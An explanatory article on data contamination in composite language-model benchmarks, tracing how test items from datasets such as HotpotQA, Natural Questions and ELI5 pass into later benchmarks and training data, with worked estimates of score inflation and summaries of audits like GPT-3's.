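# Data contamination in benchmarks built from older public datasets

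## Composite benchmarks, source datasets and the kinds of overlap

Data contamination is the presence of test items, or parts of them, in a language model's training data. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers use benchmarks to compare these models. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases with a rule for scoring the outputs. The comparison relies on the test cases being new to the model. If the questions and answers were in the training text, a high score may reflect recall rather than the reading, reasoning or summarising that the benchmark's developers meant to measure.

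Developers build a composite benchmark wholly or partly from source datasets, which are datasets released earlier for other purposes. Composite benchmarks are especially prone to contamination because copies of the source questions may have been on the public web for years before the benchmark came out.

### Items, splits and training

An item is one test case, usually consisting of a question or instruction, a text that should supply the answer, and a reference answer or summary. Researchers who publish a dataset normally divide its items into a training split for teaching a model the task, a validation split for checking it during development, and a test split for measuring the final result. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions about Wikipedia articles, with 90,564 in the training split, 7,405 in the validation split and 7,405 in each of two test splits.

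In 2018 a research team typically chose the question-answering data its model learned from, so it could easily keep training and test data separate. Large language models go through two broad stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns from web pages, books, code and other text, more than anyone can check item by item. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which may include the training splits of public datasets. Developers can use the split labels to decide which files to load for fine-tuning, but a web crawler copies every public split regardless of its label.

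HotpotQA's publishers withheld the test answers, which gives some protection. But anyone who needs answers must then use another part of the dataset. *QAScore* (2022), a paper on grading machine-written questions, describes it as common practice to use HotpotQA's original validation split as the test set. Anyone can download the answers to that split, so reuse tends to draw on the most exposed part of the dataset.

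Developers still have good reasons to reuse old data, including cost. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long documents in English and Chinese, cites the expense of fully manual annotation as an obstacle to testing models on very long inputs. Good questions are also hard to get. In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues found that crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) could seldom write a meaningful question when shown an arbitrary set of paragraphs. The team first had to map the links between Wikipedia articles and pick suitable pages by hand. Developers who reuse HotpotQA get the resulting questions without repeating that work, along with the sentences that workers marked as evidence for each answer.

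Researchers also reuse older datasets so that their results can be compared with previous work. *KGCaRe* (2026), a paper on answering complex questions, uses 500 validation questions from HotpotQA, a dataset released eight years earlier, so readers can compare its results with many others. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found reuse in roughly 40% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and they warn that it raises the chance of test items appearing in pretraining data.

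### One question and its descendants

Yang and colleagues give an example question that asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. Finding the answer, Malfunkshun, requires two Wikipedia paragraphs. The one about Mother Love Bone identifies the singer as Andrew Wood, and the one about Malfunkshun's only album names Wood as that band's singer too. In one version of the task, the model receives these two paragraphs shuffled together with eight irrelevant ones.

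Suppose this question is in the validation split and is one of the 200 HotpotQA questions in *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for long inputs. *LongBench* lengthened the reading material by using complete Wikipedia passages. It left the question unchanged, according to the notes that THUDM, the account that hosts the benchmark, posted with the data. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took LongBench's HotpotQA items and rewrote the evidence in 71% of them so that the old answer became wrong. *LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024) had already taken 124 questions directly from HotpotQA and a similar dataset and replaced names and key phrases in them.

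These relations form a small lineage graph, in which each arrow runs from a dataset to one built from it. HotpotQA has arrows to LongBench and LV-Eval, and LongBench has an arrow to LastingBench. The graph is still growing, and *ProxyCoT HotpotQA*, by oaimli, adds another lengthened version of HotpotQA, with 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per item.

In LongBench, the Malfunkshun item would combine a new context with a question and answer from 2018. An unedited web page that had carried the question for five years would now contain a LongBench question. This is inherited overlap: overlap with training data, or between splits, that a composite benchmark takes over from a source dataset. Lengthening the context does not remove this overlap. Bai and colleagues avoided the training splits of their source datasets, with one exception, because models might have trained on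 them, but public copies of the validation questions remained available.

### What can lie behind a correct answer

A model may answer "Malfunkshun" for several quite different reasons, and discussions of contamination often run them together.

The training data may contain the full item, for instance because a crawler copied the dataset file with its questions and answers. The model can then answer by completing text it was trained on, so a correct answer is not evidence that it can combine information from two paragraphs.

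Source-text overlap, which is weaker and far more common, occurs when the training data contain the passage behind an item but not its question and answer. HotpotQA's passages come from English Wikipedia, a standard ingredient of pretraining data, so most large models have probably been trained on the paragraphs about Andrew Wood, though not necessarily on the question that joins them. This is fine in a test of factual knowledge, where remembering Wikipedia is the ability being tested, but it undermines a test of reading a long document because the model can answer from memory without using the document.

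Training text may also contain a paraphrase or translation of the item that gives away the same answer. For example, a quiz page might ask which group Andrew Wood sang with before Mother Love Bone. The usual way to search for contamination is n-gram matching, which looks through training text for runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens from a test item. It finds verbatim copies well, but it can miss a paraphrase, which may share no long run of words with the original. Fang and colleagues make this point about string matching in general.

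Fine-tuning on HotpotQA's training split is legitimate, because Yang and colleagues published the split for that purpose and the test questions stay unseen. But it makes the test less new to the model. The training and validation questions came from the same collection process, in which crowd workers wrote about the same hand-picked set of Wikipedia pages and the same 42 lists of comparable things. A model trained on 90,564 such questions has learned their usual phrasing, the expected length of an answer and the sort of fact the workers liked to ask about. Its score can't be fairly compared with that of a model that never trained on HotpotQA, even if no test item leaked.

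A model can answer some questions without any exposure to the test data. Yang and colleagues give the example of whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. General knowledge of basketball is enough to answer that without any article, and a guess between the two names is right half the time. Yuan and colleagues treat such common-sense answers as a separate problem from test data in the training set. When they took questions from one of LongBench's datasets, they removed by hand those that a model could answer without the text.

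A copied item, a copied passage and a paraphrase each put some part of the test into the training data. Legitimate practice on the training split and general knowledge do not. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, draw the lines in a similar way, though not an identical one. Their starting definition is that the training set and the test set have at least one element in common:

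*D*<sub>train</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>test</sub> ≠ ∅

Taken literally, this covers only exact copies. They therefore distinguish cases where the training data included the input text alone, the text with its answers, altered copies, or part of a benchmark's source material or an outdated version of it. The last category is the closest to inherited overlap. They exclude gains from better command of the language or earlier exposure to the type of task.

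Some of the research that Cheng and colleagues survey counts overlap as contamination only if it raises the score. That usage makes it awkward to describe a model that has trained on a test item and gained nothing from it. It is clearer to use "contamination" for the presence of test material in the training data, and "score inflation" for the amount by which a score exceeds what the model would get on comparable unseen items.

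### How benchmarks score an answer

How much contamination inflates scores, if at all, depends partly on the scoring rule. Exact match gives credit only when the output is identical to the reference, so "rock band Malfunkshun" scores 0 if the reference is "Malfunkshun". Exact match is by far the most widely used rule. Bean and colleagues found it, alone or with other measures, in 81.3% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed.

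F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the output's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the output). For "rock band Malfunkshun", precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.5. F1 weights all words equally, which can produce odd results. Yuan and colleagues use the reference answer "Attention is all you need" as an example. The output "CNN is all you need" gets the key word wrong but scores 0.8 because it shares four of the five words, while "Attention matters", which gets the key word right, scores about 0.29.

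For summaries, where many wordings are acceptable, developers often use ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the output and the reference, though not necessarily side by side. If the reference is "the council approved the new budget" and the output is "the council rejected the budget", the longest common sequence is the four words "the council the budget". That is 4/5 of the output and 4/6 of the reference, and the harmonic mean of the two is about 0.73, although the output reverses the meaning. Because all these measures give higher scores to outputs that share the reference's wording, a model that has memorised a reference summary can outscore one that writes an equally good summary in different words.

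The closed-book score is a model's score when it is given the question without the document that should supply the answer. It can be calculated with any of the measures above. If a model outputs "Malfunkshun" without being given either paragraph, the item counts towards its closed-book score.

Fang and colleagues ran this check on HotpotQA and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached an exact match of 0.41 without documents and 0.69 with them. On MuSiQue, a dataset from 2022, its closed-book score was 0.27. They take the high scores as a strong sign that models memorised portions of the datasets, and suggest that HotpotQA's earlier release gave it more time to enter training data. They may be right, but the closed-book score cannot establish this, because general knowledge or Wikipedia articles in the training data would also let a model answer without the documents. Fang and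 colleagues also suggest that the gap between the two datasets could arise because MuSiQue's questions depend more on their documents.

### The arithmetic of inflation

Suppose that a share *c* of a benchmark's items was exposed in training. The model scores *e* on those items, and would have scored *u* on the same items had they been unseen. On the rest it scores *r*. Then:

observed score = *ce* + (1 − *c*)*r*

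score without exposure = *cu* + (1 − *c*)*r*

score inflation = *c*(*e* − *u*)

Subtracting one line from the other removes the unexposed items, so the formula holds even if they are easier or harder than the exposed ones.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, of which 60 were in the training data, so *c* is 0.30. The model scores 0.80 on those 60 items but would have scored 0.50 if it had not seen them in training. Inflation is 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.09, or nine percentage points. If the model scores 0.55 on the other 140 items, its published score is 0.625 and its score without exposure would have been 0.535.

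Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that all 200 items were exposed, but only through their source texts, and that this exposure raises the score on them by 0.02. The score is inflated by two points even though every item was exposed, so the percentage of exposed items does not measure the inflation.

*u* is difficult to measure because a model that has trained on an item cannot also take the test as if it had not. The nearest substitute in the same results is *r*, the score on the unexposed items. This works fairly well in the first invented example, where *e* − *r* is 0.25 and the true difference is 0.30. But exposed items may well be easier, since websites copy questions about famous people and events more often than questions about obscure ones. If the model would have scored 0.70 on the 60 exposed items anyway, the true inflation is only three points, but the comparison with *r*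 still gives 7.5.

Training a second model on the same data without the test items would come closer to a direct measurement, but it requires the full training data and computing power, which outsiders rarely have. Researchers can instead write new questions, at the risk of making them harder or easier than the old ones. They can also change the facts in the source text, but the model must then follow a document that contradicts what it learned elsewhere, which is harder than the original task. The share *c* is also uncertain when a developer does not disclose the training data.

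Any estimate of *u* also depends on what "unseen" means. If the comparison items are new questions about old Wikipedia articles, the benefit of training on Wikipedia appears in both *e* and *u* and cancels out. If they are questions about articles written after the model's training ended, that benefit stays in the difference and counts as inflation. The same model can therefore have two different but correct inflation figures on the same benchmark.

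## Repeated questions in question-answering datasets and their passage into KILT, 2018 to 2021

GLUE, a set of nine English tasks from 2018, was an early composite benchmark. In one task, a model judges whether a film review is positive, and in another, whether one sentence follows from a second. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built all nine tasks from existing datasets because researchers had implicitly agreed that these were challenging and interesting. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the field came to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress.

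Wang and colleagues worried most that developers would fit their models to the test answers. Nobody had published the test labels for four of the nine datasets, and developers had to upload their models' outputs to a website for scoring. The site accepted two submissions a day, which made it hard to work out the hidden labels by trial and error.

By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the human estimate of 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with eight harder tasks in *SuperGLUE*. They accepted a task only if its training data had already been published, to limit the risks of brand-new datasets. Developers could train only on SuperGLUE's own copies of its datasets, because some other public copies had different splits and their training data might have included SuperGLUE test questions.

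Overlap between splits had already distorted scores on WNLI, a GLUE task in which a model has to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. Some sentences appear in both the training and validation splits with opposite labels, so a model that memorises the training examples gets the matching validation items wrong. One of GLUE's baseline models scored 9.9% on the validation split, although the task has only two possible answers. For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues made sure that the splits of this task had no sentences in common. The overlap was easy to notice because it pushed scores far below chance. When a repeated question keeps its answer, overlap raises the score instead, so researchers have less reason to look for an error.

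### Repeats in three question-answering datasets

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, looked for repeats of this second kind in three datasets for open-domain question answering, where a model gets a question without a passage that contains the answer. Natural Questions consists of queries people typed into Google, TriviaQA comes from trivia websites, and WebQuestions combines search-engine queries with answers from a database of facts. No question appears twice word for word in any of the three.

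Lewis and colleagues measured two kinds of overlap between the training and test splits. One is answer overlap, where a test question shares its answer with a training question, though the two questions may be quite different. An automatic count found it in 63.6% of test questions in Natural Questions, 71.7% in TriviaQA and 57.9% in WebQuestions. TriviaQA's figure is high partly because the dataset accepts an average of 13.7 versions of each answer, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions, which makes a match more likely.

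Question overlap means that a training question is a paraphrase of the test question and has the same answer. Software misses too many paraphrases and wrongly flags too many other questions to give a reliable count, so Lewis and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 questions from each test set and had three expert annotators check them. For each question, an annotator saw up to 50 training questions with a similar answer and marked any that were paraphrases. The annotators found at least one paraphrase for 32.5% of the sampled questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions.

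Most of the repeats are very close. The Natural Questions test set includes "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and the training set includes "who played pink in the movie the wall". When Lewis and colleagues examined 100 overlapping pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, 14 required some ability to recognise a paraphrase, and 5 required more. In one of the harder pairs, the test question asks which North Sea island both St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived on. The training question asks where Aidan founded a monastery and mentions a 1970s folk-rock band with the same name as the island.

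The annotation seems fairly reliable, since two annotators agreed on 93% of a sample of 100 questions. Annotators may have missed some repeats because of the limit of 50 candidates, and they also accepted some loose matches. For example, they paired a WebQuestions item about the last time the New York Mets won the World Series with one about when the team won the pennant, which is a different title.

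Random splitting explains how the repeats arose. Many people ask the same thing in slightly different words, and the publishers of all three datasets assigned each question to a split at random, without regard to its near-twins. Suppose a test question has *k* paraphrases elsewhere in the collection, and a share *p* of the collection goes into the training split. The chance that at least one paraphrase ends up in the training split is then about

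1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

In the version of Natural Questions that Lewis and colleagues used, the training split holds about 86% of all questions. A test question with one paraphrase therefore has an 86% chance of having that paraphrase in the training split, and one with two paraphrases has a 98% chance of having at least one there. Removing exact duplicates beforehand doesn't change these odds, because the paraphrases remain. To prevent the overlap, a publisher would have to group paraphrases before splitting the data and assign each group to a single split.

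### Scores on repeated and new questions

Lewis and colleagues then obtained the answers of several well-known systems and scored them separately on three groups of test questions. The first group has question overlap with the training split. The second has only answer overlap, meaning that the question is new but its answer appears in the training split. In the third group, both the question and the answer are new.

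RAG, DPR and FiD answer questions using passages they retrieve from Wikipedia. T5-11B and BART answer only from what they learned in training. Lewis and colleagues also built two lookup baselines, which find the most similar training question and return its answer. One compares questions by TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning. The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions, from 0 to 100.

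| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, training answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup by embedding | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Lookup by TF-IDF | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

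The systems differ widely in ways the overall scores do not show. T5-11B is the best on repeated questions, six points ahead of FiD, but it is 25 points behind FiD on questions with new answers. BART's overall score of 26.5 may not reflect even modest factual knowledge, since looking up the nearest training question scores 26.7. On TriviaQA, the same lookup scores 28.9 and BART 26.7.

Systems that answer without documents can sometimes match those that retrieve them on new material. On WebQuestions, T5-11B scored 22.0 on questions with new answers, about the same as the retrieval systems DPR (22.2) and RAG (21.1). But T5-11B had also trained on the validation splits, which Lewis and colleagues did not check for repeats, so it may already have seen some of the questions counted as new.

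Lewis and colleagues put the average gap between repeated and non-repeated questions at 63 points. The conference version, published the following year as Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2021), gives 61. The difference between the first and last groups, averaged over all systems and datasets, is about 60. That average falls to about 56 without the two lookup baselines, which can only return training answers and so always score zero on questions with new answers.

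Even 56 points would overstate the effect of repetition. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries, numbers and public figures, are rarer in the group with new answers, so that group would be harder even if no questions were repeated. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021) divides test questions into those that overlap with the training data and two kinds of new questions: those that combine familiar elements in a new way and those about unfamiliar entities.

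### Rebuilding FiD's score

FiD's overall score on Natural Questions can be calculated from its scores on the three groups. Repeated questions make up 32.5% of the test set, questions with only answer overlap make up 31.1% (63.6 minus 32.5), and questions with neither make up 36.4%.

0.325 × 71.3 + 0.311 × 48.3 + 0.364 × 34.5 = 23.2 + 15.0 + 12.6 ≈ 50.8

Repeated questions account for 23.2 of these 50.8 points, so 46% of FiD's correct answers are to questions that appear in its training data with different wording.

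The result is slightly below the reported 51.4, probably because of sampling. The 32.5% comes from the 1,000 annotated questions, while the 51.4 comes from all 3,610 questions in the test set, and a random sample of 1,000 can easily be off by a point or two. The same calculation gives a result 0.6 to 2.5 points too low for every system in the table, as expected if their shared sample contained slightly fewer repeats than the full test set. For FiD, the gap would close if about 35% of the full test set were repeats.

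The inflation formula *c*(*e* − *u*) roughly estimates how much the repeats add to FiD's score. Here *c* is 0.325, *e* is 71.3, and *u* is the unknown score FiD would have reached on the same questions without the repeats. The closest substitute for *u* is 48.3, the score on new questions with training answers, because the repeated questions also have answers from the training split. This gives an inflation of about 7.5 points. Using 34.5 instead gives 12 points, but this comparison mixes the benefit of a familiar question with that of a familiar answer. Both estimates are probably too high, since the repeated questions may be easier to begin with.

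### What KILT changed

Two of the datasets with repeated questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, became part of a composite benchmark in the same year. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) combined eleven datasets that rely on Wikipedia, including HotpotQA, to cover question answering, fact checking, dialogue and two other tasks. Lewis and Riedel worked on both KILT and the overlap study.

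Each of KILT's source datasets used its own version of Wikipedia, so researchers had to process millions of articles again for every dataset, and results were hard to compare. To solve this, Petroni and colleagues moved all the datasets to a single copy of Wikipedia from 1 August 2019, with 5.9 million articles. For each item, they located the article that contained the original evidence and searched it for the passage that best matched the old one. If the match was too poor, they dropped the item from the validation or test split, which removed 18% of those items on average. They kept every item in the training splits.

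KILT put all its datasets into one format, kept the test answers private, and scored systems through a public leaderboard. It also added a score that gives credit for an answer only if the system finds the right Wikipedia page.

All these steps concern the evidence for an answer or how a system is scored, and none compares test questions with training questions. If a source dataset's training split had a paraphrase of a test question, and the evidence for the test question was still in Wikipedia, both questions went into KILT.

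KILT's new test set for Natural Questions came from unreleased data that the dataset's publishers gave to Petroni and colleagues. The questions that other researchers had been using as a test set became KILT's validation set, so its validation scores are based on the collection in which Lewis and colleagues had found 32.5% repeats. Scores on the new test set were three to four points lower than on validation. Fewer repeats or harder questions could explain the drop, but the scores alone are not enough to determine the cause. Keeping questions secret prevents anyone from training on them directly, but a secret question can still be a paraphrase of a public one.

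How much overlap KILT inherited depends on how each source dataset was split. For Zero Shot RE, a dataset of questions about relations such as where a person studied, Petroni and colleagues followed the original design and put different relations in each split, so a system trained on questions about universities is tested on a different relation. For Wizard of Wikipedia, a dialogue dataset, they used the "unseen" split for validation and testing. KILT thus kept the safeguards against close repeats that both datasets already had.

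Combining datasets may also create overlap between training and test data that no single dataset had. All eleven KILT datasets draw on Wikipedia, so a fact in one dataset's training split may answer a test question in another. Petroni and colleagues trained a search component on eight of the datasets together and found that it located the right pages more often than one trained only on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They take this as a sign of synergies between the datasets, but shared facts may account for part of the gain.

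### ELI5 and its paraphrases

The clearest case of inherited overlap in KILT is ELI5, a dataset of questions that need an answer of a paragraph or more. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) collected its 272,000 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One question is how jellyfish function without brains.

Fan and colleagues warned that a model could do well on test questions by memorising similar ones from the training data. To prevent this, they computed the TF-IDF similarity of every pair of questions and drew the validation and test splits only from questions without a close neighbour. A simple check seemed to support the method, since returning the answer to the nearest training question scored 12.5 on ROUGE-L, while their best model scored 23.1.

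This filter can miss paraphrased questions because TF-IDF compares words. "Why is the sky blue?" and "What gives the air above us its colour in daytime?" mean the same thing but have hardly any words in common.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, compared questions in KILT's ELI5 data by meaning. For each of 300 validation questions, they used a neural search system to find the seven most similar training questions. Three crowd workers judged whether each pair asked approximately the same question, covered a similar topic or was unrelated, and Krishna and colleagues checked the judgments by hand. They found that 81% of these validation questions had at least one paraphrase in the training split, and all had at least one training question on a similar topic.

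The crowd workers often disagreed about what counted as the same question. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The 81% figure is therefore less reliable than those from Lewis and colleagues, whose annotators reached 0.85 on a similar scale. The figure may also be too low, since a paraphrase outside the seven closest matches would not count.

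Krishna and colleagues also tried to detect the paraphrases automatically, with a classifier trained on GLUE's dataset of Quora question pairs. It flagged 46% of the same 300 questions. The classifier often missed paraphrases with very different wording, so using it to clean the dataset would have left many repeats in place.

Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues (2021), in *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks*, confirmed that the splits overlap but found much less overlap than Krishna and colleagues reported. They compared the distributions of similarity scores between splits and did not have people judge individual pairs, so the two results are hard to reconcile. They may also have worked with a different copy of the data. The KILT version has 272,634 training questions, while Fan and colleagues reported 237,000.

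### Answers without the right documents

Krishna and colleagues had found the overlap while investigating their own system, which had ranked first on KILT's ELI5 leaderboard. The system searches Wikipedia for relevant paragraphs and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. To find out whether the paragraphs mattered, they replaced them with random Wikipedia paragraphs and changed nothing else. ROUGE-L on the validation set fell only from 24.4 to 24.2.

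Volunteers who compared answers written with relevant paragraphs to answers written with random ones also saw little difference. They preferred the answers based on relevant paragraphs by 40% to 33% in one setting, and those based on random paragraphs by 37% to 31% in another. The remaining comparisons were ties.

The language model therefore had to get its material from somewhere other than the paragraphs. Krishna and colleagues had pretrained it on books from before 1919 and then fine-tuned it on ELI5's training split. Books that old are unlikely to explain how to shield electronics from solar flares, so the training answers are the obvious source. They name the overlap as a major reason why the model ignored the paragraphs. They also suggest that, because the human answers on Reddit had little in common with the Wikipedia paragraphs, fine-tuning may have trained the model to make little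 use of them. The experiment with random paragraphs cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

The system's answers had about the same ROUGE-L scores whether or not a question had a paraphrase in the training set. On the 300 questions that people had judged, the system scored 24.3 with a paraphrase and 24.8 without. With the classifier's labels, which cover the whole validation set, the scores were 24.6 and 24.2. However, the system found the right Wikipedia page more often when there was a paraphrase. Its first result was correct for 14.0% of the questions with one and 5.3% of those without.

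About a third of the test questions in Natural Questions are repeats, and scores differ greatly between repeated and new questions. In ELI5, four-fifths are repeats, but the scores hardly differ. One reason could be that the comparison group has only 53 questions, all of which still have a training question on a similar topic. But the main reason is probably ROUGE-L itself, as some trivial baselines' scores on the validation set suggest.

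| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| BART with DPR | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest answer to the seven most similar training questions | 21.1 |
| Longest human answer, compared with the other human answers | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Best-matching answer to the seven most similar training questions | 28.5 |

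Repeating the question five times scores higher than two systems that search Wikipedia and write an answer. An answer to a random, unrelated question scores as high as RAG. The leaderboard system outscores the human answers, although readers preferred the human answers by 68% to 14%. Because the measure barely distinguishes answers from non-answers, its scores are also unlikely to show whether a model remembered a good answer or wrote a mediocre one. The small difference in scores between repeated and new questions is therefore weak evidence that the overlap was harmless.

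The last row shows how well answers copied from the training split can score. Krishna and colleagues got 28.5 by choosing the training answer that best matched the references, which a real system could not do because it does not have the references. But a system could copy the longest of the seven answers, and this scored 18.5 on the hidden test set, ahead of both RAG (14.1) and BART with DPR (17.4).

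### Dividing the data again

Krishna and colleagues propose two ways to prevent such overlap. Publishers can search for likely paraphrases automatically and have people confirm and remove them, or they can reserve whole subjects for testing, for example by keeping all questions about sports out of the training split. Simply deleting the repeats from the existing splits would leave fewer than 300 of KILT's 1,507 validation questions for ELI5, so they recommend pooling all the questions and dividing them again.

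Fan and colleagues later released a preliminary new version of ELI5 without most of the paraphrases, and Mahapatra and colleagues measured much less overlap between its training and validation splits. The actual overlap may be higher. The new version excludes questions above a certain level of similarity, and Mahapatra and colleagues also measured similarity automatically, so both methods could miss the same paraphrases, as the Quora classifier did.

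A new split also helps only when developers control what a model trains on. Krishna and colleagues could rule out other sources of contamination because they had pretrained their language model on old books. A model pretrained on web pages may have learned from the original Reddit threads, however the questions are split.

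## Training text that contained the source datasets, 2020 to 2023

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, could attempt a dataset's questions without fine-tuning on it. Its developers trained it mainly on web pages, along with books and Wikipedia, and then tested it by placing a few solved examples before each question. Splitting a dataset into training and test items no longer keeps the test items out of such a model's training data, because web crawlers can collect text from either split.

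Some test questions were online before the datasets existed. TriviaQA's questions come from trivia websites, and Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that web pages listing trivia questions with their answers are ready-made training data for closed-book question answering. Dataset publishers can withhold the test answers, but they don't control the original pages.

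### The GPT-3 audit

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tried to remove text that overlapped with benchmarks from GPT-3's training data before they trained the model. They searched the data for every run of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark's validation or test split, ignoring case and punctuation. At each match they cut out the 13 words and a window of 200 characters around them. They discarded leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters, and dropped any document that the cuts broke into more than ten pieces. They ignored runs that matched more than ten training documents, because most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate.

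A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues estimated how much the remaining overlap affected the scores.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) marked a benchmark item as "dirty" if any run of *n* words in it also occurred in GPT-3's training corpus, and as "clean" otherwise. It set *n* for each benchmark according to the length of the shortest items, with a minimum of 8 for ordinary tasks and a maximum of 13. It then compared GPT-3's score on the clean items with the model's score on the whole benchmark. The paper treated a clean score more than 1% or 2% lower as a sign that the model might have memorised some of the dirty items.

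The comparison is a version of the inflation formula. If *c* is the flagged share, *e* the score on flagged items and *r* the score on clean ones, then

full score − clean score = *ce* + (1 − *c*)*r* − *r* = *c*(*e* − *r*)

This equals the score inflation only if GPT-3 would have scored *r* on the flagged items too, had they been unseen.

The rule was deliberately strict and counted an item as dirty after a single match. The search covered the full corpus, but GPT-3 trained on only 40% of the filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. An item could therefore be flagged because of a page that GPT-3 never trained on. In a quarter of the benchmarks, the rule flagged more than half the items.

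The table shows seven of the datasets. In QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, the model reads a passage and answers questions about it. In LAMBADA it supplies the last word of a passage from a novel, and in PIQA it picks the better of two ways to do an everyday task. Scores are F1 for the first three datasets and accuracy for the rest.

| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Full score | Flagged items | Clean items |
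|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 7,353 | 99.5% | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 11,873 | 93.8% | 69.8 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| DROP | 9,536 | 93.3% | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 42.9% | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 28.6% | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| TriviaQA | 7,993 | 17.4% | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 1.4% | 29.9 | 32.7 | 29.8 |

Most scores hardly changed when Brown and colleagues removed the flagged items, and scores on benchmarks with more flagged items did not rise or fall more than the others. They concluded that either the flagging rule had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect. They put an asterisk beside the results for PIQA and for Winograd, a set of pronoun puzzles. They had found 132 of the Winograd puzzles in the training data. They also left out five language-modelling benchmarks because almost all of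 the benchmarks' text was in the training data.

### Passages without their questions

The figures above 90% mostly come from matching passages. Brown and colleagues inspected matches by hand for QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, and always found the source passage in the training data without the questions and answers. SQuAD, for example, takes its passages from Wikipedia and includes the passage in every item, so one copy of a Wikipedia paragraph in the training data is enough to flag all the questions about it.

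*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei et al., 2021) repeated the procedure for FLAN, a Google model whose pretraining corpus was more than four times as large as GPT-3's, and found the same pattern. Over 99% of the items in DROP and SQuAD 2.0 had a match in the training data, but both the question and the answer matched for only five items in SQuAD 2.0 and for none in DROP.

Sanh and colleagues searched C4, a public web corpus, for each part of a test item separately. In ANLI, a benchmark where a model judges whether a short statement follows from a passage, they found matches for 337 of 1,000 passages but only 6 of 1,000 statements.

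Having seen a passage in training seems to help a model little when the test question includes the passage. GPT-3 scored only 1.5 points higher on the flagged items in SQuAD 2.0 than on the clean ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports many matches for SQuAD but no gain in score, and in *DataComp-LM* (2024) the model did slightly better on SQuAD after the most heavily matched items were removed.

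These results do not establish what happens in a long-context benchmark, where a model that remembers an article can answer without searching the input. An auditor would also need the closed-book score to detect this.

### Difficulty, chance and paraphrase

Flagged items may be easier or harder than clean ones for reasons unrelated to memorization, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their anagram tasks, GPT-3 solved 76.2% of the flagged puzzles and 37.4% of the clean ones, but the training data did not typically contain the puzzles with their solutions. The matching rule had flagged trivial puzzles, in which the letters were hardly scrambled.

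PIQA is harder to judge. The formula gives an inflation of 0.286 × (89.9 − 79.3), or about three points. Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged items were simply easier, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop on the clean items. They could not prove this, so they marked the result with an asterisk. Later researchers avoided the problem by deliberately adding test items to training data, so they knew which items a model had trained on.

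When a rule flags nearly everything, the clean subset is too small or too unusual to be a good comparison. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 7 points lower on the clean items than on the full set, while FLAN scored higher on the clean items (33.0) than on the full set (22.4). Both audits found the passages in the training data but not the questions with their answers, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain either difference.

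The 9.8-point gap in QuAC could well be random, because only 38 of its items were clean. If scores on individual items have a standard deviation of 40 points, an average over 38 items has a standard error of about 6.5 points. For DROP's 638 clean items, the standard error would be only 1.6 points, so GPT-3's gap there more likely reflects a real difference between the two groups. Brown and colleagues also thought that the clean items came from a slightly different distribution.

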